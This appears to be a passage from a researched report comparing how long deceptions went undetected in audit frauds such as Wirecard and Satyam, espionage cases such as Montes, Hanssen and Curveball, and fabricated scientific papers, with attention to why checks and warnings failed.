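| Detection lag | At least 5 years | At least 4½ years | At least 3 years 4 months |
| Outcome for the auditor | Two partners convicted; a tribunal found no proof of fraud by the firm | Sanctions for breach of professional duties | Settled fraud charges |

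These lags are longer than the survey's 24 months for false accounts, but the cases became famous because they were large, and large frauds usually last a long time. The cases are more useful for showing how a false figure can go undetected through repeated audits than for estimating a typical lag.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that entered the DAX, the country's main share index, in September 2018. It said that in countries where it had no licence to process card payments, it referred merchants to partner companies that had one. The partners supposedly handled the payments and owed Wirecard the fees, minus a commission. Most of the group's reported operating profit came from the subsidiaries that dealt with three of these partners.

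KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes how the profits entered Wirecard's books. Each quarter the partners emailed statements of the payments they had processed, and Wirecard used these to record its revenue. The partners were supposed to pay most of what they owed into escrow accounts, as security against losses such as refunds to cardholders. An outside trustee managed these accounts and confirmed the total held for each Wirecard company every quarter, without listing individual payments. Wirecard's accountants then adjusted the balance in their books to match.

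The auditor, EY, obtained confirmations from the same partners and the same trustee. KPMG found no discrepancy between the trustee's confirmations and the books, but the accountants had copied the balances from the trustee, so the two could hardly have differed. Bank statements would have been an independent check, but KPMG could find none for about €1 billion of payments into escrow from 2016 to 2018. It could trace only €85 million of payments from the partners to bank statements, and those statements came from Wirecard's own banking subsidiary.

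KPMG received no evidence that Wirecard had assessed the trustee's reliability before appointing it. After Wirecard collapsed, the *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money to confirm the balances directly.

#### The warnings

Munich prosecutors allege that Wirecard's executives had agreed by the end of 2015 to invent revenue from the partner business. The European Securities and Markets Authority's review of the German supervisors, *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), dates the first public doubts to April 2015, when a *Financial Times* blog began questioning the company's accounting. Either the false accounting started earlier than prosecutors allege, or the journalists had first found a different problem.

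In September 2016 a whistleblower contacted the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, which examined listed companies' accounts before the state regulator, BaFin, became involved. The whistleblower pointed out that what Wirecard was owed from payment processing roughly equalled what it owed, but only at group level. Subsidiaries in places such as Dubai and Ireland did not appear to have the matching debts in their books. The panel was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, and it closed that examination in December after finding no sign that they were wrong.

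This is the safest choice for the first warning, because it was specific, concerned the right part of the business and reached a body that could act. Exposure came 45 months later. If the 2015 blog is counted as the first warning instead, the warned period is 62 months.

More detailed allegations followed in 2019. On 24 April the *Financial Times* reported that the three partners had supplied 95% of the group's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Wirecard published its 2018 accounts the next day, with a clean opinion from EY. In October the newspaper published internal documents that attributed business with one partner to 34 named clients. It reported that eight had closed by the time of the supposed business, and that another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Six days later Wirecard appointed KPMG to conduct a special investigation.

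#### The special investigation

The trustee ended its relationship with Wirecard in the last quarter of 2019, just as KPMG was starting work, and reportedly stopped answering requests. On its recommendation, a law firm took over as trustee. Wirecard told the investigators that the money had moved to two other banks. The bank statements that KPMG received were electronic copies and did not mention Wirecard.

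KPMG then visited a branch of one of the banks, where an employee told the investigators on 4 March 2020 that the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. Later that month EY passed on scans of letters, apparently from both banks, that named Wirecard companies as the owners. KPMG still wanted a direct reply from the department at each bank that handled such enquiries, but neither had replied by the end of April. KPMG was told that the coronavirus pandemic was the reason.

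Two other tests had reassuring results but could not establish that the sales were real. Wirecard supplied more than 200 million payment records for December 2019, and they agreed with the partners' statements to within 0.017%. The records came from a Wirecard platform and the statements from its partners, so the agreement showed only that the two sets of figures were consistent. KPMG also found 32 of 33 supposed customers in official company registers, but a false customer list can include real companies.

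Wirecard's former head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, admitted forging documents that went to both KPMG and EY, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). At least one was forged for KPMG's investigators, who had asked for the authorisation behind a €50 million payment that Wirecard received in 2018, supposedly from an escrow account. Von Erffa denied involvement in the wider fraud.

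KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. When Wirecard (2020) announced the results on 28 April, it said that the investigation had found no incriminating evidence of forged accounts. The NZ Herald reported that the chief executive, Markus Braun, told journalists there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances". The following week, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) claimed that the partner revenue met the standard of proof for an ordinary annual audit, and listed the partners' and trustees' confirmations among the documents supplied.

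#### The collapse

EY still had to approve the 2019 accounts. On 16 June 2020 it informed Wirecard that, according to the banks, the confirmations for €1.9 billion in trust were forgeries. This led Wirecard to announce on 22 June that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. KPMG had asked for the same check with the banks but finished its report without it, so its six-month investigation left open whether the money existed. Another seven weeks passed before EY had the answer.

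Wirecard's accounts were false, but the criminal trial over who was responsible is still going on. Braun blames a fugitive former colleague, Jan Marsalek, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026). In September 2026 the judges called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless, according to a report by the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Milliardenbetrug*. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the expected date of the verdict on Braun and two co-defendants. Moechel's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion.

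In 2023 Germany's audit oversight body fined EY €500,000 for breaches of professional duty in its Wirecard audits and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. The body faulted how EY did its work but did not find that EY knew the accounts were false. In this report's terms, Wirecard's insiders deceived EY, and EY passed the deception on to investors, to whom its reputation made the false accounts more credible.

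### Satyam

Satyam Computer Services was a large Indian outsourcing company whose shares also traded in New York. On 7 January 2009 its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, confessed in a letter to the board that 50.4 billion rupees (about $1 billion) of the 53.61 billion Satyam had reported in cash and bank balances did not exist. He wrote that the deception had begun as a small gap between real and reported profits and had grown over the years. In December 2008 he had tried to have Satyam buy two companies connected with his family, which would have replaced the imaginary assets with real ones. Shareholders revolted and the deal collapsed within hours.

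The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which brought charges in 2011, dated the fraud from at least 2003 to September 2008. It found that managers had created more than 6,000 false invoices and forged bank statements to show that customers had paid them. The known warning was an anonymous email alleging fraud, which reached an outside director in December 2008, about three weeks before the confession. Unlike the Wirecard fraud, this one therefore went undetected for almost the whole period without a known warning.

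Satyam's auditors were Indian affiliates of the international firm PwC. Auditors normally request confirmations directly from a client's bank and have the bank reply directly to them, so that the client cannot tamper with the answer. According to the SEC, these firms routinely let clients handle both the requests and the replies, and rarely followed up with the banks. Satyam's confirmations passed through its management and Wirecard's came from a trustee, so neither company's auditors had an independent check.

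Indian authorities disagreed about whether the auditors were dishonest or merely careless. In 2015 a criminal court in Hyderabad convicted Raju and nine others, including two partners of the audit firm, who appealed. India's securities regulator barred the firm's network from auditing listed companies for two years, but in 2019 an appeal tribunal overturned the ban. The tribunal held that the regulator had evidence of negligence but had not proved that the firm took part in the fraud.

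Satyam also shows why a confession is poor evidence that monitoring works. Raju confessed because he had run out of ways to fill the gap, not because an auditor had found it. If the December purchase had gone through, the false balances might have disappeared from the accounts before anyone discovered them.

### Tricolor

A more recent American case involves Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars on credit to buyers with poor credit records and borrowed against those loans. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. In December federal prosecutors charged its founder and its chief operating officer with fraud, and two other executives pleaded guilty. The prosecutors allege that, from about 2018, Tricolor pledged the same car loans to more than one lender and altered data in its reports to lenders so that bad loans would count as collateral.

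The alleged deception at Tricolor lasted about seven years, until lenders began to question the data in August 2025. A lender that checked its list of loans against Tricolor's records could find every loan present and every payment in order. It would have had to compare its list with another lender's to discover that the same loans had been pledged to both.

### BF Borgers

BF Borgers was a small Colorado audit firm with hundreds of clients listed on US markets or registered with the SEC. On 3 May 2024 the SEC charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings made between January 2021 and June 2023. The SEC found that at least three-quarters of the filings by 369 clients relied on audits or reviews that did not meet the required standards.

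According to the SEC, staff acting on Borgers's instructions copied the previous working papers for a client, changed the dates and presented them as a record of new work. The papers described planning meetings that never took place and recorded approvals that neither Borgers nor a second reviewer had given. The firm nevertheless stated in its audit reports that it had followed the standards, which is the "pretense of knowledge" that Cardozo described in the Stern case.

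The firm and its owner settled the charges immediately, so no court tested them. They agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from practising before the SEC. The charges were announced 40 months after the first filings they covered. The lag was longer if the copying began before January 2021.

The first warning is harder to date. Inspectors from the US audit oversight board had already found deficient audits at the firm, but those findings were evidence of poor work rather than invented records. An inspector could have checked for invented records by comparing one year's audit papers with the next year's, or by asking a client whether the planning meeting had taken place.

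Checking the clients' accounts would have been a less reliable test, because many of the accounts may have been correct. After the charges, the clients had to hire new auditors and have the work redone.

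## Spies inside government and intelligence sources who lied

Satyam and Wirecard reported false bank balances, which someone could have exposed by asking the banks directly. A similar check would not expose a spy whose reports to his employer are accurate. An informant who makes up his information is much more like the two companies, because his reports themselves are false.

### How long American spies lasted

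The fullest figures on spies come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre. The department set it up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for well over a decade. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who spied or tried to during those years. Herbig worked from public sources and grouped people by the date they started. The table's last column is recalculated from her counts.

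| Began spying | People | Intercepted before passing anything | Spied for five years or more | As share of all | As share of those who passed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 | 25 | 37% | 40% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 | 19 | 26% | 42% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 | 12 | 18% | 25% |

Herbig calls the fall from 37% to 26% to 18% "heartening", but the drop from 37% to 26% disappears when people who never passed any information are excluded. Among those who did, the share lasting five years or more was 40% in the first group and 42% in the second. In the 1980s a wave of young enlisted men tried to sell secrets for cash, and most of them failed. Intercepting them was useful, but it doesn't show how quickly investigators caught people who had started passing information.

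That leaves the drop to 25% in the last group, which is the group most exposed to right truncation, because anyone who began in 2005 and was still spying in 2015 is missing. Herbig's appendix makes it possible to see how much this matters. It gives a start date and an arrest date (or another end date, for people who defected or died) for all 209. Counting the people with at least five years between the two dates, and this time keeping the failed attempts in, gives these shares:

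| Began spying | People | Five years or more from start to arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 29 (43%) |
| 1980s, counting only arrests up to the end of 2001 | 66 | 17 (26%) |
| 1980s, counting all arrests up to 2015 | 74 | 25 (34%) |
| 1990s | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| 2000–2015 | 39 | 4 or 5 (10–13%) |

The two rows for the 1980s cover the same decade of recruits. A list compiled at the end of 2001 would have put the share of long cases at 26%. Eight more people were then discovered, all at least 18 years after they started, and the share rose to 34%. The share for 1990s recruits, measured about as long after their decade ended as the 2001 list was for the 1980s, is 29%, so there is no sign that they were caught faster. Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from people who began in 2000 or later. Six of those 39 people began in 2011 or later, so their cases could not have reached five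 years before the data ended.

The mix of offences also changed. In the first two groups, about 95% of cases were classic espionage, in which someone passes defence secrets to a foreign government. In the last group, 78% were, and the rest included leaks to the press. Leaks tend to have a short lag because the agency learns of them when they are published.

Herbig's durations measure how long people spied, which can be much shorter than the time to exposure. Robert Lipka, a soldier posted to the National Security Agency, sold documents to the Soviet Union from 1965 to 1974. The FBI did not arrest him until 1996, after a KGB archivist had defected to Britain with notes on old cases. Three Americans who had begun working for East Germany in 1972, 1976 and 1980 were all arrested in October 1997, after US intelligence obtained East German files. A new kind of check uncovers a backlog of old cases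 like these.

These figures cover only spies whose cases became public. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier PERSEREC study of 150 cases, notes that other cases remain classified, some identified spies were never prosecuted, and nobody knows how many spies were never identified. No event like the Arthur Andersen collapse has made it possible to estimate what share of spies are detected.

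### How investigators caught them

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, examined the motives of 139 Americans charged with spying and how they were caught. They give no full count of cases by means of detection, partly because the government keeps many of its methods secret, but their evidence suggests that a good many spies were caught when they first offered secrets. Since 1976, at least 16 of them had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to do so. Each time, the FBI intercepted the approach, sent someone to buy the material, and made an arrest.

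Others made mistakes that no investigator could have planned for. Robert Haguewood told an off-duty policeman he met in a bar, not knowing the man's job, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets. Another man threw a package of classified papers over the Soviet embassy wall with a note asking for money, but the Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department. Walker's former wife reported him. Taylor and Snow were struck by how badly most of these people carried out their spying, and worried that a careful spy might be very hard to catch.

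Excluding defectors, 23% of detected spies were caught on their first attempt between 1945 and 1977, and 38% from 1978 onwards. Taylor and Snow attribute the rise to better counter-intelligence and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which let a secret court authorise wiretaps whose results prosecutors could use at trial. The court approved an average of 530 surveillance orders a year between 1980 and 1994, compared with about 177 approvals a year by the attorney general between 1965 and 1974. The law probably helped, but the 1980s also brought the wave of inept volunteers, and a rising share of them would have raised the first-attempt figure even if the FBI had changed nothing.

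Tapping an embassy's telephone catches people who call the embassy, but not people whom a foreign service approaches. In Herbig and Wiskoff's data, all but one of the Americans recruited by a foreign intelligence service passed information. Routine vetting also failed to catch at least six people, who went through security screening while they were spying and kept their clearances.

The people in the three cases below all passed initial screening. Each detection lag ends at the arrest, although investigators had settled on a suspect some months earlier.

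| | Ana Montes | Robert Hanssen | Manuel Rocha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Defense Intelligence Agency | FBI | State Department |
| Start | December 1984 | November 1979 | About 1981 |
| First warning | 1996 | August 1990 | 2006, according to press reports |
| Arrest | September 2001 | February 2001 | December 2023 |
| Trigger | Clues about an unnamed Cuban agent | Information from the Russian side | Undercover approach |
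| Detection lag | 16 years 9 months | 21 years 3 months | About 42 years |

### Ana Montes

In the summer of 1984, Ana Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, where she openly expressed her anger at US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. A fellow student who was secretly helping Cuban intelligence asked if she would translate some news articles for friends. That December, at dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence officer, she agreed to work through the Cubans to help Nicaragua. These details come from the DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). PERSEREC instead dates her spying from 1980. The four-year discrepancy is large, given that Montes pleaded guilty and then talked to investigators for two years.

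Montes secretly traveled to Cuba in March 1985. That September she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence to the defense secretary and the armed forces. The DIA did not then give applicants lie-detector tests. It relied on a 1980 FBI background check that had found her loyal and of flawless reputation, which was probably accurate at the time.

The agency's security staff received a fuller check on Montes in the summer of 1986, and her political views came up. She told the investigator that she was loyal and that the constitution entitled her to criticise government policy. In July a security official ordered a written referral so that managers could consider dismissing her while she was still on probation. The staff took advice, dropped the referral and cleared her for the most sensitive material.

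At her five-year reinvestigation in 1991, she volunteered that she had given a false date for an incident in her past when she applied for the job. The official who reviewed the file thought she had a tendency to twist the truth and that her honesty was still some cause for concern, but the lie was six years old and the agency renewed her access. The following spring she requested her own security file under the Privacy Act, and the agency sent it to her. She photographed the investigators' reports and gave the pictures to the Cubans.

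In 1994 she passed a polygraph test. The agency kept polygraph charts for only 90 days, so nobody could review hers when doubts arose later. The Inspector General's office recommended keeping such charts for at least 35 years.

The physical controls had little to detect, because Montes took no documents out of the building. She knew the guards searched bags at random, so she memorised what she read and wrote it up afterwards. She also assumed the agency could trace her computer use, so she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. The controls changed her behaviour and probably reduced how much she could pass on, but they did not expose her.

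Meanwhile, her supervisors gave her high ratings and performance awards. Many officials thought of her, some grudgingly, as "Ms Cuba", although analysts and managers outside the DIA rated her less highly. She briefed senior officials and members of Congress, sat on the group that set priorities for gathering human intelligence on Cuba, and advised the Pentagon after Cuban fighters shot down two civilian aircraft in 1996. She could therefore influence the US government's view of Cuba as well as pass its information to the Cubans.

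It is hard to establish whether she slanted her assessments. She told investigators that she had tried never to write anything she could not support with the available intelligence, which is a sensible precaution for a spy but also normal practice for a good analyst. In 1998 she contributed to a Pentagon assessment that Cuba's armed forces posed a negligible conventional threat to the United States. Critics became suspicious of the assessment after her arrest, but Cuba had lost its Soviet subsidies and its forces had shrunk, so an honest analyst could easily have reached the same conclusion.

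The first warning that meets this report's definition came in 1996, when a colleague told DIA security that he was worried about Ana Montes. The doubts raised in 1986 were about her opinions, and nobody then suggested that she was working for someone else. Scott Carmichael, the DIA counter-intelligence officer who later wrote a memoir of the case, *True Believer* (2007), interviewed her in response to the warning. He found nothing he could use, and the agency took the matter no further.

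Four years later Carmichael heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. The FBI knew a few facts about the person, including a visit to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay at a particular time. Carmichael searched the agency's records for people who matched, and the results included the woman he had interviewed in 1996. The FBI needed some persuading, but in 2001 its agents secretly searched her flat and recovered messages from her laptop. They arrested her on 21 September.

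The Inspector General's office said the investigation was a model of efficiency once there was a suspect, but it found little to praise before that point. One counter-intelligence official told the reviewers that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky", and the reviewers noted that many others had said much the same.

### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and moved to counter-intelligence in New York, where his job was to catch Soviet spies. In November 1979 he offered his services to Soviet military intelligence. He stopped in 1981 after his wife found him in the basement with a message from the Soviets. He started again in October 1985, this time for the KGB, and continued until December 1991. He resumed spying in 1999 and was arrested in February 2001. He was actively spying for only about nine of those twenty-one years, and during the gaps there were no meetings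 or payments for anyone to notice.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) reports that in 25 years the FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him for a financial disclosure form. It reinvestigated his background once, in 1996. The investigators did not interview him, had no access to his personnel file or credit reports, and spoke mostly to references he had nominated. They still found several causes for concern, which nobody resolved.

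He was not especially careful. He put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He repeatedly searched the FBI's case database for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could log such searches, but the FBI looked at the logs only after someone had made an allegation. When technicians found that he had tried to install password-cracking software on his office computer, he said he was trying to connect a colour printer. The security manager accepted this and put nothing in his file.

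In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, who was also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the Inspector General's office concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify a follow-up, and no one followed up. The FBI had no rule requiring the supervisor to pass on such a report and no office assigned to receive it. Ten and a half years passed between this warning and Hanssen's detection, almost exactly half the total time his spying went undetected.

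#### The search for someone else

The FBI knew for most of this time that something was wrong. Late in 1986 it learned that the Soviets had arrested two KGB officers who were its most important sources. A six-person task force tried to work out who could have betrayed them, but the FBI's records were too poor to show which employees had had access to the cases. In September 1987 the task force reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. It had found none mainly because the records that might have contained such evidence did not exist.

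Two further studies were unsuccessful. One worked through old allegations in date order and had reached the 1960s when the FBI abandoned it. In 1991 the FBI and the CIA set up a joint unit, which listed 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations but made no comparable list of FBI employees.

One of the 40 was Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whom the FBI arrested in 1994. Ames had betrayed the same two KGB officers a few months before Hanssen did, so their loss could not by itself reveal a second spy. Investigators did come to believe there was one, but they thought from early on that he worked for the CIA, and they concentrated on one CIA officer whose behaviour sometimes looked suspicious. An extensive investigation found nothing conclusive against him, yet the investigators became more convinced that he was the spy. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report presenting him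 as a KGB spy, although several senior FBI managers doubted that he was. Throughout the search for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

Hanssen found the investigation in the case database in the spring of 1999, because staff had uploaded documents that were meant to stay off it. Within a day he had the name of the CIA officer whom the FBI suspected in his place. He told his debriefers that he went back to the KGB that year partly to warn it about the case and so "save" the officer.

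Information from the Russian side ended Hanssen's spying. Late in 2000 the FBI obtained a file from a former Russian intelligence officer. It expected the file to confirm the case against the CIA officer, but the file included a recording of the spy's voice, which agents recognised as Hanssen's. The FBI then moved him to a headquarters job where it could watch him. It arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he was due to retire, after he had left a package for the Russians.

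Hanssen told the Inspector General's office that a proper financial disclosure requirement would have deterred him more than any other measure, but a spy's opinion about what would have stopped him deserves some scepticism. The database logs are stronger evidence, because they already recorded his searches for his own name and someone only had to read them.

### Manuel Rocha

Manuel Rocha joined the State Department in 1981, served in Havana and on the National Security Council staff, and was US ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. Prosecutors said he had worked for Cuba since about 1981. In November 2022, an FBI agent posing as a Cuban intelligence officer messaged him on WhatsApp. Over three meetings, Rocha spoke proudly of nearly forty years of service to Cuba and called the United States "the enemy". The FBI arrested him in December 2023. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced in April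 2024 to 15 years in prison.

The Associated Press reported in 2024 that a Cuban army defector had told Félix Rodríguez, a retired CIA officer in Miami, in 2006 that Rocha was a spy. Rodríguez thought it might be an attempt to smear a man known for his anti-communist views. He said he passed the tip to the CIA anyway, and that the agency was also sceptical. If that account is right, the deception continued for about seventeen years after the warning.

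Rocha's case surfaced eight years after PERSEREC's data closed. He belongs in the group that began spying in the 1980s, and adding him would raise the number in that group who spied for five years or more from 19 of 45 to 20 of 46. The share would barely change, but the group's total time undetected would rise much more, by about four decades.

### Curveball

The remaining cases concern sources who gave intelligence services false information. The best documented is that of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who applied for asylum in Germany in 1999 and was known to the Americans by the codename Curveball. He said he had helped build biological weapons factories mounted on trucks to hide them from inspectors, and had seen the results of a 1998 accident that killed a dozen technicians. President George W. Bush's commission on the Iraq weapons intelligence, led by Laurence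 Silberman and Charles Robb, reconstructed the case in its 2005 report.

#### Who could question him

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, began questioning him in January 2000 and passed summaries to a unit of the DIA, which turned them into almost 100 American reports by September 2001. The BND told the Americans that he disliked them and spoke no English, and would not let them interview him. The DIA unit saw its role as passing the reports on and did not try to establish whether he was truthful. CIA analysts, who relied on the reports most heavily, were reading an American version of a German account of what he had said in Arabic.

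Only one American met Curveball before the war. In May 2000 the CIA sent a doctor on loan from the Defense Department to take a blood sample that might show whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and that he spoke good English.

#### How one man came to look like several

One person had supplied a hundred reports, which can easily feel like a body of evidence, and three other sources seemed to support him. One was an asylum seeker who mentioned transportable weapons facilities in a single report in June 2001 and retracted the claim in October 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that this man was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his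 original report or link the notice to it. Analysts went on citing him, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used him as one of four sources when he described the mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

British assessments of the mobile factories also rested largely on Curveball, so their agreement with American assessments made his account seem corroborated but added little independent evidence. In the spring of 2003 American forces found two trailers in northern Iraq, and the CIA and DIA announced that they were probably mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at pictures of the trailers and recognised parts of them. Later investigators concluded that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons.

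#### The warnings

Some of the doubts came early. Janabi told the *Guardian* in 2011 that German officers had tracked down his former boss in 2000, and that the boss had flatly denied that the trucks existed. The BND thus kept using Janabi even though an independent check in the first year had contradicted him.

In April 2002 another foreign service, widely reported to be Britain's, told the CIA that it was not convinced Curveball was wholly reliable and that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, but that it was still inclined to believe much of what he had reported. Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the route that trucks supposedly used to enter and leave one of the sites he had described. Analysts assumed the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

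That autumn a CIA division chief, Tyler Drumheller, asked a BND officer over lunch if the Americans could interview Curveball. The officer advised against it, saying Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. Drumheller's staff raised this with other parts of the CIA in December and January, and the analysts who believed Curveball defended him. Drumheller said he also warned the agency's leaders before Powell's speech. George Tenet, the director, and John McLaughlin, his deputy, said they did not remember hearing that Curveball might be a fabricator.

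The day before the speech, the doctor who had met Curveball read the draft and emailed his concerns to a CIA official. The official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said. A few days after the speech, UN inspectors went to the site with the wall and found that the wall was solid, so the trucks could not have got through.

#### The withdrawal

After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators in Iraq checked Curveball's employment record and found that he had lost the relevant job in 1995, before most of what he claimed to have seen. The Germans finally let the CIA question him in March 2004, and he could not explain the discrepancies. In May 2004 the CIA declared that he appeared to have been fabricating and withdrew the reports. He publicly admitted the fabrication in 2011.

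The period from January 2000 to May 2004 lasted 52 months. The first warning came after 27 months if we count from the message of April 2002, and after about half a year if we count from the former boss's denial to the Germans. If the denial counts, the people who controlled Curveball had good reason to doubt him for nearly four years, while the people who depended on him most did not know it.

### Cuba's double agents

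During the 1980s the CIA believed it had a network of agents inside Cuba. In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected in Vienna and told the CIA that nearly all of these agents were working for Havana. Cuban state television confirmed this a few weeks later by presenting some of the agents and showing film of American officers leaving equipment for them. The DoD Inspector General's office described the operation as highly effective and dated it from 1978 to 1987, so the programme as a whole went undetected for about nine years.

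The CIA had tested these agents, and several had passed polygraph examinations. The CIA could also compare the agents' reports with each other, but the same Cuban officers decided what all of them said. Several agents under one controller are no better as a check than one agent, and may be worse, because their agreement is reassuring.

Reports from genuine agents would have broken the pattern, but the CIA seems to have had too few such agents in Cuba for their reports to stand out. It learned this only from Aspillaga, a defector from the Cuban service, and even he knew only part of what Cuba was doing. Montes had been at the DIA for nearly two years when he defected, and she went on spying for another fourteen.

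### Garbo

Unlike the victim in the Cuban case, Germany never found out in time to respond that it was being deceived by Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. In 1941 Pujol persuaded German intelligence in Madrid to send him to England as a spy. He went to Lisbon instead and used guidebooks and newspapers to write reports about Britain, where he had never been. In one letter he claimed that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. The British brought him to London in April 1942, and for the rest of the war he and an officer of MI5, the security service, invented a network of sub-agents that eventually numbered 27.

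Much of what they sent was true, and the deception was often in the timing. Garbo sent an accurate warning of the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. It was postmarked before the landings, but the British made sure it arrived afterwards. His German handlers regretted the delay and praised the report. Another time, one of his imaginary agents should have seen a fleet assembling in Liverpool. To explain why the agent hadn't reported it, Garbo told the Germans that he had fallen ill and died. MI5 put a death notice in a local paper, and the Germans agreed to pay the widow a pension.

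On 9 June 1944, three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo told the Germans that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would fall on the Pas-de-Calais, some 250 kilometres to the north-east. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks. When no second landing came, Garbo explained that the Allies had done better than expected in Normandy and had changed their plans. At the end of July, his German handlers told him that he had won the Iron Cross.

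German intelligence had other agents in Britain who could have contradicted Garbo, but the British controlled all of them. Dummy landing craft and false radio traffic supported his story. The British were also reading German ciphers, so they could see which of his claims the Germans believed and adjust the next message accordingly. Hanssen had a similar advantage when he read the FBI's files on the search for him.

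Garbo deceived the Germans for nearly four years, from his first invented letter to their surrender in May 1945. A book about the British operation made his role public in 1972. Measuring to that date would give a lag of three decades, but by then there was no German command left to correct its mistake. The people who relied on him never detected the deception, so a German dataset of exposed cases would not have included it.

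### Why events expose some deceptions and not others

Curveball's story depended on facts that could be checked independently, such as whether he had held a job in 1998 and whether trucks could drive through a gap or a wall blocked it. One visit or one personnel file was enough to settle each of these, and the difficulty before 2003 was getting to Iraq to look. His claims were also easier to disprove because they described the present and the recent past. Garbo's most important claim was a forecast, and a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can say, sometimes truthfully, that the plans changed.

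The same tests would probably have cleared Montes, and a good score would have brought her more access. Other analysts might have detected a slant in her emphasis if they had worked through the same evidence without seeing her conclusions, but she could have passed that test by keeping her analysis unslanted and only passing what she learned to Cuba.

Spies leave evidence mainly where they deal with the other side. Hanssen left some in his bank account and in the database logs. Montes left very little inside the DIA because she memorised documents, which looks exactly like reading them. The foreign services they worked for held the fullest evidence about both, in files and messages that the United States obtained through defection, purchase or interception. An agency can try harder to obtain such material, but it cannot control when a Russian officer will sell a file.

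The FBI tested Rocha instead of waiting for evidence to turn up. It sent him a message to which a loyal former ambassador and a Cuban agent would respond differently. A loyal one would have reported or ignored it. Such tests require either a suspect or a willingness to try them on many honest people, and they work badly on someone who expects them. Hanssen, who had spent years studying how the FBI caught spies, might well have reported such a message.

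## Scientists and forensic analysts who fabricated results

Scientists who invent results have to publish them, so anyone with the right training can examine the claims. A journal can retract a paper it decides is unreliable, usually by leaving it online with a notice telling readers not to rely on it. Researchers have measured the time between publication and the retraction notice for tens of thousands of papers.

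### Time from publication to retraction

*Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) classified the causes of retraction for 2,047 papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The papers were retracted an average of 32.9 months after publication.

| Group | Papers | Mean months to retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 697 | 46.8 |
| Suspected fraud | 192 | 29.4 |
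| Scientific error | 437 | 26.0 |
| Plagiarism | 200 | 26.0 |
| Authors with more than five retractions | 409 | 52.4 |
| All other authors | 1,638 | 28.0 |

Fraudulent papers took almost 21 months longer to be retracted than papers with honest errors, and a small number of prolific fabricators account for much of the gap. Of 241 papers that journals retracted for proven or suspected fraud after five years or more, only 25 came from authors with a single retraction. Prolific fabricators may be better at avoiding detection, but the pattern could also arise because investigators who catch someone with many suspect papers go back through everything that person published, including old papers nobody had questioned. A scientist who fabricated one paper ten years ago and then stopped may never face such a review.

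Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, studied 25,480 retracted articles from all fields, dating from 1923 to 2023. The mean delay before retraction was 1,045 days (about 34 months) and the median was 640 (21 months). They estimated that the delay was 51% longer for papers retracted over problems with the data than for those retracted for unspecified reasons, and that an investigation by the journal added 16%.

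The average retraction delay depends heavily on which publishers are sampled. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counted 46,087 retractions up to February 2026. The median delay ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society whose retractions are nearly all of conference papers, to 1,568 days at PLoS, which publishes open-access journals.

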